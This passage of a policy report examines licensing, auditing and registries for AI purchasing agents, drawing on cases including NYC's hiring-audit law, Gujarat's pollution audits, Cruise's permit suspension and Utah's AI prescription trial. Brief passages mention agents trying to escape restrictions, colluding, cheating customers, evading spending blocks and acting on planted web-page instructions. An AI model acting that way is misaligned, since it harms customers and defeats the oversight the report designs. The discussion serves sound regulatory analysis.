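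An audit requirement can fail even when the audit is simple, as happened in New York City. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to have those tools independently audited each year for race and gender bias. Employers must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The main calculation, the impact ratio, takes a few minutes. If the software puts forward 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio is 35/50, or 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics*. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no minimum for it.

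In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Employers decide for themselves whether it covers their software, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) also notes. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, might believe the law does not apply to it, or might be ignoring the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have chosen not to publish.

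The published audits were of little use to applicants either. Consumer Reports, which took part in the study, concluded in its summary, *New Research*, that job seekers could not be expected to find or use them.

The New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog, reviewed the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer protection department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, AI Audits USA reports. A newsletter from the Comptroller's office, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI. The city has promised to follow most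 of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post by a firm that sells the audits the law requires.

A licence that wholesalers had to check would avoid part of this problem, because orders from an unlicensed agent would fail. But a provider could still claim that its product was ordinary software, not an agent. The licensing body would need its own way to find such products, such as asking wholesalers which automated systems place orders with them.

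### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Auditors can be unreliable, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of another arrangement with 473 factories.

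The researchers randomly chose about half of the factories for the new system. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians visited a random sample of factories soon after the auditors to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

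Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. The factories responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much pollution varies between factories). The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment.

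This is strong evidence that auditors report more honestly when the company they inspect does not choose or pay them. The researchers introduced several changes together, so it does not show which one mattered most. The repeat visits worked partly because two technicians who measure the same chimney should get similar readings. Auditors of the bakery's agent could repeat some checks almost as easily, such as whether an order exceeded $2,000, but two honest auditors might still disagree about whether the agent got the bakery a good deal.

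A licensing body could copy most of the Gujarat system by collecting a fee from every provider, assigning auditors at random from a qualified list and sending a second auditor to repeat some of the work. California's SB 813 forbids payment that depends on the audit's result but lets the provider choose its auditor. Brundage and colleagues thought such a ban was not enough and wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026.

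### Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028

Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later. Similar laws in California and New York do not require audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the audit duty to "large frontier developers", which are companies that pass the $500 million revenue threshold and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage. Ordinary errors, such as a purchasing agent ordering too much flour, fall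 far outside this definition of catastrophic risk.

The auditor must check every year whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on its safety plan and disclosures. The auditor's report, which the lead auditor must sign, has to describe any material departures from those rules, assess the developer's internal controls, and explain the method and information used. The Act gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work but does not specifically require new tests of the model or access to its weights. The developer may insist that the auditor read sensitive material on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer followed its safety plan without establishing whether the plan works.

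The Act forbids payment that depends on the result, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The Act allows redactions for reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. Officials can ask for access to the report, but that version may be redacted too. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from public records requests, so the legislature may have expected officials to see the full report sometimes. It would have been better to give officials a clear right to read it.

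If a developer fails to have an audit, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A second-level audit under Brundage and colleagues' scheme costs about $1 million, so the first fine alone would not make skipping the audit expensive, though the damage to the company's reputation might.

Illinois will also have a small register. From January 2027, large frontier developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they file a yearly statement of their owners and contacts and pay a fee. The agency will publish a list of companies that have filed. Developers do not have to pass an audit to be on the list, and the Act does not give the agency the power to remove a company for failing one.

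### Model deployment cards

A yearly audit leaves long gaps, and regular reports from AI developers could fill some of them. Developers already publish "model cards", which mostly describe tests from before release. Hadfield and colleagues propose adding "model deployment cards", which would report how models behave in use. A developer might publish one every quarter.

A card's external figures could include how often users tried to get round a model's safeguards, how often they succeeded, and how often the model cheated or oversold a product. Its internal figures could cover the developer's own use of the model, including how often agents tried to escape their restrictions or collude with each other. Developers already have most of this information. Hadfield and colleagues would start with voluntary reports, hoping that one company's example would put pressure on the others. They think legislation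 might eventually make the reports mandatory.

For the purchasing agent, a useful card would give the number of orders, corrections, refunds and complaints for each version. Provider A might report 40 mistakes in 1.8 million orders and provider B 400 in the same number. This would not prove that A's agent was better, because B might have looked harder for mistakes. If A had found 10% of its agent's mistakes and B 100%, both agents would have made 400. An auditor could take a random sample of orders from both providers and estimate how many mistakes each had missed. If the licensing body punished every provider with a high figure, providers would learn to look less hard for mistakes.

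The cards would also describe models, not the products other companies build on them. A developer may know how often its model makes certain errors across all customers, but only the bakery's provider can say how many sacks of flour its agent ordered by mistake.

### Which results should reach a registry?

The wholesaler needs to know whether to accept the next order and has no use for a 200-page report. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Everyone else would see a summary of the audit's scope, level of assurance and conclusions, and the auditor would confirm that the summary is fair. They also suggest a public tracker showing each company's auditor and most recent results.

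A registry for agents could use a similar division:

- **Public:** the auditor's name, the date, the versions covered, the level of assurance, the overall result, any new limit on the agent and any serious finding that the provider has failed to fix in time.
- **For the licensing body only:** the full report, the provider's standing instructions, details of security weaknesses and records of near misses.
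- **With the auditor:** test questions that will be used again, and customers' names, unless the licensing body needs them to investigate.

Hadfield argues for keeping disclosures about AI models confidential because governments already use private business information, for example to collect tax, without publishing it. The same reasoning applies to the second group. If the registry announced that a particular sentence on a web page made the agent pay double, suppliers could copy that sentence before the provider fixed the fault. The registry could instead immediately limit the agent to orders under $500 and publish the explanation after the repair.

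An agent's failure should be made public, even if other details of the audit stay secret. If providers could decide which audits to publish, wholesalers would see mostly favorable ones, as may have happened with hiring software in New York. The auditor should therefore send the result to the licensing body and the provider at the same time. The provider could have a few days to correct factual errors, during which the registry should show that the result is under review. An urgent danger would justify limiting the agent before the review ends.

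## What happened where autonomous systems are already licensed?

California has stopped a fleet of driverless taxis, and Utah has let an AI system handle prescription renewals under a contract the state can cancel. No licensing body has ever had to stop an AI purchasing agent.

### California's driverless permits

A company needs a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it puts a driverless car on a public road. Inside Global Tech lists separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. Robotaxi companies must also satisfy a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

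The manufacturer holds the permit, which covers particular vehicle models within an "operational design domain", meaning the roads, areas, speeds and weather in which the cars may drive themselves. This resembles the combined licence suggested earlier for the bakery's agent.

The company must show that it can pay for the harm its cars cause, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) required this of companies that were testing, and the deployment rules require an additional amount. State law sets each amount at $5 million, however many cars the company runs.

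Companies with testing permits also report how far their cars drove and when a safety driver had to take over. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) gives a total of more than 9 million test miles for the year to November 2025.

### How Cruise lost its permits

In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to expand their driverless taxi services in San Francisco. Within days, a Cruise taxi collided with an emergency vehicle and a passenger was hurt. The California Department of Motor Vehicles told Cruise to halve its fleet during an investigation, according to The Robot Report.

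At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

Cruise met the DMV and the highway police the next day. The California DMV (2023) states in its suspension order that the video it saw at this meeting ended when the taxi first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention that the taxi had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October.

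Cruise disputed this account. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it hired, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to show officials the full video, but that internet problems had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. The firm also found that staff had not pointed out the second movement.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds:

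- the cars were not safe for the public's operation
- Cruise had misrepresented safety information
- its acts or omissions made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public
- public safety required an immediate suspension.

The taxi in the crash was running under the deployment permit. The DMV also suspended the driverless testing permit, because it was concerned that Cruise's test cars might react in the same dangerous way. It left Cruise's permit for testing with a safety driver in place. The suspension had no fixed end date. Cruise could ask for a hearing within 60 days, but the driverless cars had to stay off the road in the meantime.

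### Did the suspension work?

The decision stopped the cars quickly. Cruise learned of it at 10:30 that morning and said it would end all its driverless operations in San Francisco, KQED reported. The earlier formula for how long a revoked agent could keep trading includes the time needed to spread the news and the time that old licence checks remain in use. Both were close to zero here because only Cruise had to act. The police could also impound any car that kept running.

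Nearly all the delay came before the DMV made its decision, 22 days after the crash and 11 days after it received the full video. If Cruise had an average of 100 driverless cars on the road, they drove for about 53,000 hours in those 22 days.

The order applied only in California, but Cruise voluntarily stopped its driverless cars in other states two days later. It never regained its driverless permits in California, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing the cost and growing competition. The suspension probably hastened that decision, but it was not the only cause.

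The case is less encouraging about reporting. In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had given federal investigators a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay $500,000. California's regulator had authority over the company and met with it within a day of the crash, and the car had cameras. Even so, the regulator did not know the most important fact until another agency mentioned it. This is a good reason to check an agent's logs against wholesalers' invoices, as suggested earlier.

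The insurance requirement was also too low. Press reports put Cruise's settlement with the pedestrian at $8 million to $12 million, well above the $5 million that the deployment permit required. General Motors could afford the difference, but a small company might not have been able to.

### California's rules since April 2026

California's DMV adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026, and some took effect immediately. The rules do not change the CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxis, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026). Inside Global Tech reports that the California Teamsters, a union, has promised to challenge the rules in court.

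The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises what companies must do before deployment. A company that makes driverless cars must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. For heavy trucks, each stage is 500,000 miles. The company must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe.

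Like the bakery agent's 1,000 trial orders, the mileage alone proves little. A car that drives 50,000 miles without a crash could still crash about once every 17,000 miles on average. At that rate, a typical American driver would crash every 15 months. A little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a car would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it was no more deadly than human drivers. The DMV also looks at hard braking and breakdowns, which happen often enough to measure, but most of the evidence about serious crashes can come only after deployment.

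The text of the deployment rules, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, therefore requires a good deal of reporting from companies already on the road. They must:

- report crashes in the form and time that federal rules set
- report miles driven, and either immobilised cars or system failures that a person had to take over from, every quarter
- record sensor data from at least 30 seconds before any collision, and keep it for three years
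- pass on police notices of traffic violations within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks them as urgent
- answer the DMV's questions about incidents, which may include the software version.

The police notices give the DMV evidence that does not come from the company. An officer who issues a notice without stopping the car also sends a copy to the DMV.

Local emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, for example around a fire. The company must order its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes.

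If something goes wrong, the DMV can restrict the fleet's size, area or hours, or require a person in the car. It normally gives 30 days' written notice before restricting, suspending or revoking a permit. But it can act at once for reasons including an imminent hazard, misrepresented safety information and the use of undisclosed self-driving functions. After an immediate order, the company has five days to ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force until then. This process is close to the quick review suggested earlier for a suspended agent.

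The permit has no expiry date. A company must apply for an amendment, which costs $3,275, before it adds a vehicle model, a new area or new hours, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. A driving software update needs no amendment if it leaves the approved conditions unchanged, even though it might change how every car behaves at a crossing. Copying this rule would be a mistake for an agent whose provider often replaces the model.

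### The United Kingdom's separate duties

California issues its deployment permit for autonomous vehicles to the manufacturer. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows one company to be responsible for the technology and another to run the service, and gives each its own duties.

The government would first authorise a type of vehicle as self-driving. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. This "authorised self-driving entity" needs a good reputation, enough money and the ability to keep the vehicle safe and legal for as long as it is in use. The government's safety principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

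If nobody in the vehicle is responsible for taking over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems such as breakdowns. One company could be both the authorised entity and the operator. For the bakery's agent, the authorised entity would be whoever vouches for the product's behaviour, and the operator would be whoever runs it each day and responds when it gets stuck.

Once vehicles are in use, the government must monitor their general performance and report on it. It can demand information, fine companies, order them to fix faults, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Independent inspectors can investigate incidents to find the cause, without assigning blame. Both the criminal offences and the independent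 inspectors would have been useful in the Cruise case.

The Act is law, but the government does not plan to have the full scheme running until the second half of 2027. Nobody has yet tested the Act's powers to suspend an authorisation.

### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah's legislature set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it temporarily waive particular rules so that companies could try out AI. The office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, in October 2025 and announced it on 6 January 2026, according to Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy*. Patients with chronic conditions can ask Doctronic's AI system to renew a prescription that a doctor has already written.

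The agreement works much like a licence, but legally it is the state's promise not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the contract (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). The US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

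The system asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the drug still works. It can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. It must pass complicated cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can always ask for one.

The initial plan was for doctors to review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported. In a letter to the state's medical licensing board in April 2026, Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials described three phases:

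1. A doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. A doctor reviews each renewal soon after the system has issued it.
3. The system renews prescriptions itself, and doctors check a random sample.

Doctronic can move to the next phase only after it has shown consistent safety. But even after 250 renewals without an error, its rate of serious errors could still be about one in 100. Rarer errors would have to be caught in the later phases, and random checks may miss them.

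Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the system to the same standard as a doctor, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The contract also preserves injured patients' right to sue.

### What reached the state, and what it showed

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to submit a monthly report. The report must cover how many requests the system accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed with it, any complaints, and a random sample of cases without patients' names. Doctronic must also report any harm to a patient's health that it learns of. Patients receive contact details for the state office before they start, so they can complain to it directly.

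After about three months, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received two monthly reports and no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who attacked the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users much less likely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

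TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results after five months as percentages, which are converted below to numbers per 1,000 requests.

| The system's decision | The reviewing doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information, such as a lab result | 65 |
| Pass to a doctor | Agreed | 193 |
| Pass to a doctor | Thought this was too cautious | 87 |

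The 65 cases show why the first phase matters. Without a doctor's approval, the system would have renewed those prescriptions, though the renewals might not have hurt anyone.

The results are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing. The state has started an independent review. The doctors also judged each renewal from the information the system had gathered, so if the system failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor might not have known to ask either. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to patients' existing health records, which would help with this problem.

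### The medical board's objection

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the trial. The board had learned of the agreement only after it took effect. Its members argued that a renewal is a medical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose or check for new side effects.

The state refused the next day. Officials said that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that the AI office could change or cancel the trial if it missed its safety targets. The board is only advisory. The contract lets the AI office end the agreement at any time for any reason. Doctronic would then lose its protection from the state's conduct laws. The office has not used this power, so the trial provides no evidence about whether suspension would work.

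The refusal was reasonable while doctors approved everything, but that justification will not apply in the third phase. The office that would then decide on a suspension also chose the company and set up the trial. A body that had no part in choosing the company might find it easier to admit a failure.

Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, has criticised the contract as unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if errors hurt patients, according to TechTarget. She also warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to a tool after the original review. The contract offers some protection against this, since Doctronic may provide only the services in its approved proposal and needs the office's written consent to amend it.

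Utah has meanwhile widened its experiment. By October 2026 it also had pilots with the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

### A medical licence for AI

Alon Bergman and Ezekiel Emanuel of the University of Pennsylvania, with the physician Robert Wachter, proposed a national licence for medical AI in April 2026. It would apply to systems that plan and carry out care without a person supervising each step. Eric Bressman, also at Pennsylvania, had argued for a similar approach in 2025. In an interview with Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, Bergman describes how an AI system might get a licence to work in a rural clinic that has lost its doctors:

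1. It takes all three parts of the US medical licensing exam and any relevant specialist exams, and must score at least as well as the median recent human candidate.
2. It works in the clinic under supervision, like a newly qualified doctor, while clinicians review its cases.
3. It receives a licence for a limited scope in that setting. It might take medical histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician.
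4. It must renew the licence every year or two, with monitoring in between.

The exam would probably exclude few systems. Language models have done well on questions from the medical licensing exam since 2023, and some may have been trained on similar questions. An exam designed for people also rests on the assumption that anyone who can answer hard questions can do the simpler parts of the job, which may not be true of a model.

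Supervised practice would reveal more, because it tests the system on the clinic's own patients. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its developer had reported good results, but researchers at the University of Michigan found in 2021 that it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis at their hospital. Bergman therefore wants every health system to test such tools itself. He also argues that reviewing models before release misses much of the danger, because the risk to patients depends on how a clinic uses the system.

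A proposed federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, which Congress has not created, would run the scheme with funding from developers' fees. States would have to accept its certificates but could still set rules on supervision and on what the systems may do. Hospitals and clinics would have to report harm and be ready to stop using a tool.

Renewal every year or two would be too infrequent to catch a bad update, so the licence would also need a rule about updates, like the one suggested earlier for the bakery's agent. The economics of occupational licensing also raises the question of whether such rules would protect patients or existing practitioners.

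### Which conditions would work for software agents?

Cruise ran its own fleet on known streets, and a serious crash in San Francisco was unlikely to go unnoticed. The provider of the bakery's agent resembles Cruise in one respect, because it runs all 10,000 copies and could stop them as quickly as Cruise stopped its cars. Several conditions used for cars and medicine could apply to the provider with small changes.

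| Condition | Equivalent for the bakery's agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A safety driver, or a doctor who approves each case | The baker approves every order at first, and later only unusual ones | The baker may approve orders without reading them |
| A fixed area and top speed | Software blocks unapproved suppliers and orders above $2,000 | An agent with a web browser may find a way round the block |
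| A recorder that keeps the 30 seconds before a crash | A log of what the agent read and compared before each order | The provider controls the log |
| An emergency zone that cars must avoid | Every copy stops buying from a supplier whose page contains planted instructions | Someone has to find the page first |
| A smaller fleet | Fewer customers or a lower spending limit | Customers may switch to a riskier agent |

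The emergency zone is the most useful of these, and proposals for agent licences have mostly overlooked it. The provider's copies of the agent place 20,000 orders a day, or about 14 a minute if spread evenly. If the provider blocked a supplier within two minutes of a warning, at most about 28 more orders could reach that supplier. The licensing body would not have to suspend the agent, and the bakeries could keep buying from other suppliers.

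Human approval can be practical if small customers check their own orders. If each order took two minutes to check, a baker with two orders a day would spend four minutes on them, while the provider would need more than 80 full-time staff to approve all 20,000 daily orders. The licensing body could require customers' approval during the first month and after any serious incident.

A state's control over its territory would be less useful for enforcing licenses on AI agents than on self-driving cars. California could order Cruise off its roads, and the police could seize a car that disobeyed. But an agent can work for a Californian bakery from a server in another country, so the state would have to act through the wholesalers and payment companies that deal with the agent. Pharmacists in Utah already have a similar role, because a prescription renewal from an AI system has no effect until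 a pharmacy fills it.

The biggest difference is probably that harm from agents is harder to see than harm from cars. If the agent pays 5% too much on a $1,900 order, the bakery loses about $90 and may never notice. Nobody else sees the loss, and no police officer writes a report. A car regulator can learn a lot by waiting for accidents, but a licensing body for agents would have to look for harm.

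Suspension also caused fairly little disruption in California because passengers could take an ordinary taxi or a Waymo. Utah's patients could likewise go back to their doctors if the state ended the trial. A bakery whose agent is suspended can telephone its wholesaler, as long as someone still knows what to order and from whom. A licence could require the provider to give each customer an up-to-date list of suppliers and usual orders, so that the licensing body could suspend the agent without leaving 10,000 bakeries short of flour.

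## Is licensing feasible, what would it cost and which agents would escape it?

A licensing body for AI agents would first have to decide which software counts as an agent, and might then receive thousands of applications. California's car regulator has neither problem, because cars are easy to identify and only a few dozen companies have permits to test driverless ones. Most of the published objections to AI licensing concern frontier models. Some apply even more strongly to agents already in use, while others mostly don't apply.

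### Four kinds of rule and what each one needs

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) compares the technical and institutional feasibility of disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Technical feasibility is whether engineers have an agreed way to do what a rule demands. Institutional feasibility is whether a government has the staff, expertise and powers to administer the rule. The paper does not assess whether Congress would pass it.

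| | Technical condition | Institutional condition | A warning from experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers can collect the information | Officials can tell whether it is true | When US agencies had to list their uses of AI, the smaller ones struggled |
| Registration | A clear test of which systems must register | Staff to check entries and pursue those who stay off the register | Almost 55% of a sample of clinical trials broke federal reporting rules, and officials avoided punishing anyone |
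| Licensing | A standard for passing, and a rule for updates | Experts to approve, monitor and revoke | From 1986 to 1992 the US drug regulator's median review took 2.8 years |
| Auditing | Agreed measures of qualities such as fairness | Trained, independent auditors with enough access | Health inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time on whether to cite a major violation |

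Licensing has all the problems of registration and some of its own. A vague entry may be acceptable in a register, but a licensing body has to approve or refuse each application. Guha and colleagues compare testing AI models with crash-testing cars, which works because engineers know how cars crash. A general-purpose model is "taskless", so nobody can list all its uses in advance, let alone test them. Developers also update their models often, and the licensing body has to decide which updates require a new application. It would struggle to hire people who can judge this, since fewer than 1% of new American PhDs in AI go to work for the government.

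Yet the US already licenses some AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 950 AI-enabled medical devices by August 2024. It has also begun to handle updates through "predetermined change control plans", under which one approval covers limited future changes but not, for example, a move to a different group of patients. A similar plan for the bakery's agent could let the provider install a new model that passed an agreed set of trial orders, while adding trade credit would still require a new application.

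The FDA can do this because each device has a defined job. A purchasing agent also has one, so the "taskless" objection is much weaker for the bakery's agent than for the model it runs on. The objection still largely applies to a general assistant that renews insurance one day and chases refunds the next.

The number of applicants is a bigger problem when licensing agents than when licensing models. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but a small firm can build an agent on another company's model.

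### Could a regulator approve agents as it approves drugs and aircraft?

Under approval regulation, a firm may not sell a product until a regulator has approved it on the basis of experiments. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes this for the most capable models and bases the process on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. A developer would need permission to start a very large training run. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. The regulator would check the results and set the conditions for using the model.

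*Certified Safe* points to the safety of American commercial aviation, which had only two deaths between 2010 and the time the paper was written. A collision near Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people and ended that remarkable record. Aircraft certification also suits agents in one respect, because a type certificate covers a design however many copies the manufacturer builds. The provider's 10,000 copies could share one certificate. But an aircraft design can stay in production for decades, while the provider may change its model every month.

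Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell considered the drug model in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They concluded that a simple copy would fit frontier AI badly, for four reasons:

- It is hard to define the product.
- Nobody knows enough about the possible harms to put sensible odds on them.
- The harm can spread.
- Many different parties shape the system before it reaches the user.

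The second reason matters less for a purchasing agent, because its likely failures, such as overpaying or ordering too much, are familiar and easy to price. The last two reasons still hold. An agent that has read a planted instruction can pass it to other agents, whereas a bad drug harms the person who takes it. And if the bakery's agent orders 400 sacks, the fault may lie with the model developer, the provider or the baker's own instructions.

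Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval regulation, and they think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI rules could solve some of these problems. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) goes further, arguing that approval rules can produce the missing knowledge. Drug companies learned how their drugs worked because they needed evidence to enter the market. A fine gives a weaker incentive, since a rich company can treat it as a cost of doing business.

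The FDA's history supports this, but also shows how slow the process can be. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a chemical used in antifreeze killed more than 100 people, and a year later Congress required companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe. The FDA had 60 days to object after each submission. It could not demand trials showing that drugs worked until 1962, after another disaster. A licensing body for agents could likewise begin with crude tests and improve them, as long as the early failures were small.

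Speed is a harder problem. The FDA's median review of a standard drug application had fallen to 10.1 months by 2018, and researchers suspect that the agency saved some time by accepting weaker evidence. An agent whose model changed monthly would go through ten versions during such a review. Bringing a new drug to market is also expensive. Guha and colleagues cite a median of $1.141 billion, although most of that pays for research that a purchasing agent would not need.

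### The 2023 proposal was for a narrower licence

Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, made an influential case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They suggested that a developer might need a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop it. The developer would keep the licence by showing that it followed safety standards.

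They also thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules look inadequate. Licensing the systems of 2023, they thought, could excessively burden developers. They warned that regulation can strengthen established companies, and suggested subsidies to help smaller ones comply.

By this test, the bakery's agent should not need a licence, because even 400 sacks of flour do not threaten public safety. Hadfield and Koh instead argue for licensing agents because they deal with strangers who can't judge them and may not be able to sue anyone. This concern about trust between businesses may justify a register or a bond more easily than a full licence.

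### Would a licence protect established companies?

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, argues against AI licences in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. Broadcasters originally had to serve the public in return for theirs, for example by offering a diversity of voices. Wheeler says the industry gradually weakened these duties while keeping its protection from competitors, and he expects the same to happen with AI licences, to the benefit of the largest AI companies. He calls OpenAI's licensing proposal "two-thirds of the right idea", but would prefer a new agency that enforces standards for everyone who offers AI.

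The comparison with broadcasting is imperfect because the FCC has to limit the number of licences to stop stations on the same frequency from interfering with each other. A licensing body for agents could license every provider that met the standard, as governments do with drivers. Wheeler's favourite example of a good standard is a giggling Elmo toy, which had to meet FCC limits on radio signals whatever its design. Many such devices need authorisation before sale, which is close to a product licence with a narrow, measurable test.

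His objection about incumbents still applies in another form, because the fixed cost of a licence favours large providers even when anyone may apply. Providers of agents are often much smaller than developers of frontier models, so this matters more for agents. Suppose 2,000 agent products need licences, and the licensing body spends 20 staff-days a year on each product and another five on each monthly update. That comes to 160,000 staff-days a year, or about 730 full-time staff. If each costs $200,000 a year, the body would cost about $145 million a year, or $73,000 per product. A provider that earns $50 a year from each customer would need about 1,450 customers to cover a fee of that size.

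A narrower scheme would be far cheaper. If only 200 products needed a licence, and approved change plans left two updates a year to review, the body would need fewer than 30 staff and the fee would fall to about $27,000. These figures leave out the provider's own audits and paperwork, which could easily cost more than the fee.

A licensing body would also take months, if not years, to set up, according to an estimate in Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, which summarises work by Guha and colleagues. The current US government does not want one. According to the Hoover Institution, an executive order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily share frontier models with federal evaluators but rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing.

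Doing without a licensing law also has a drawback. The Cato Institute criticises the White House for dealing with frontier models case by case. It notes that if Congress set up a vetting scheme, officials would at least have to publish their reasons and allow appeals.

### What licences for people do to price, entry and quality

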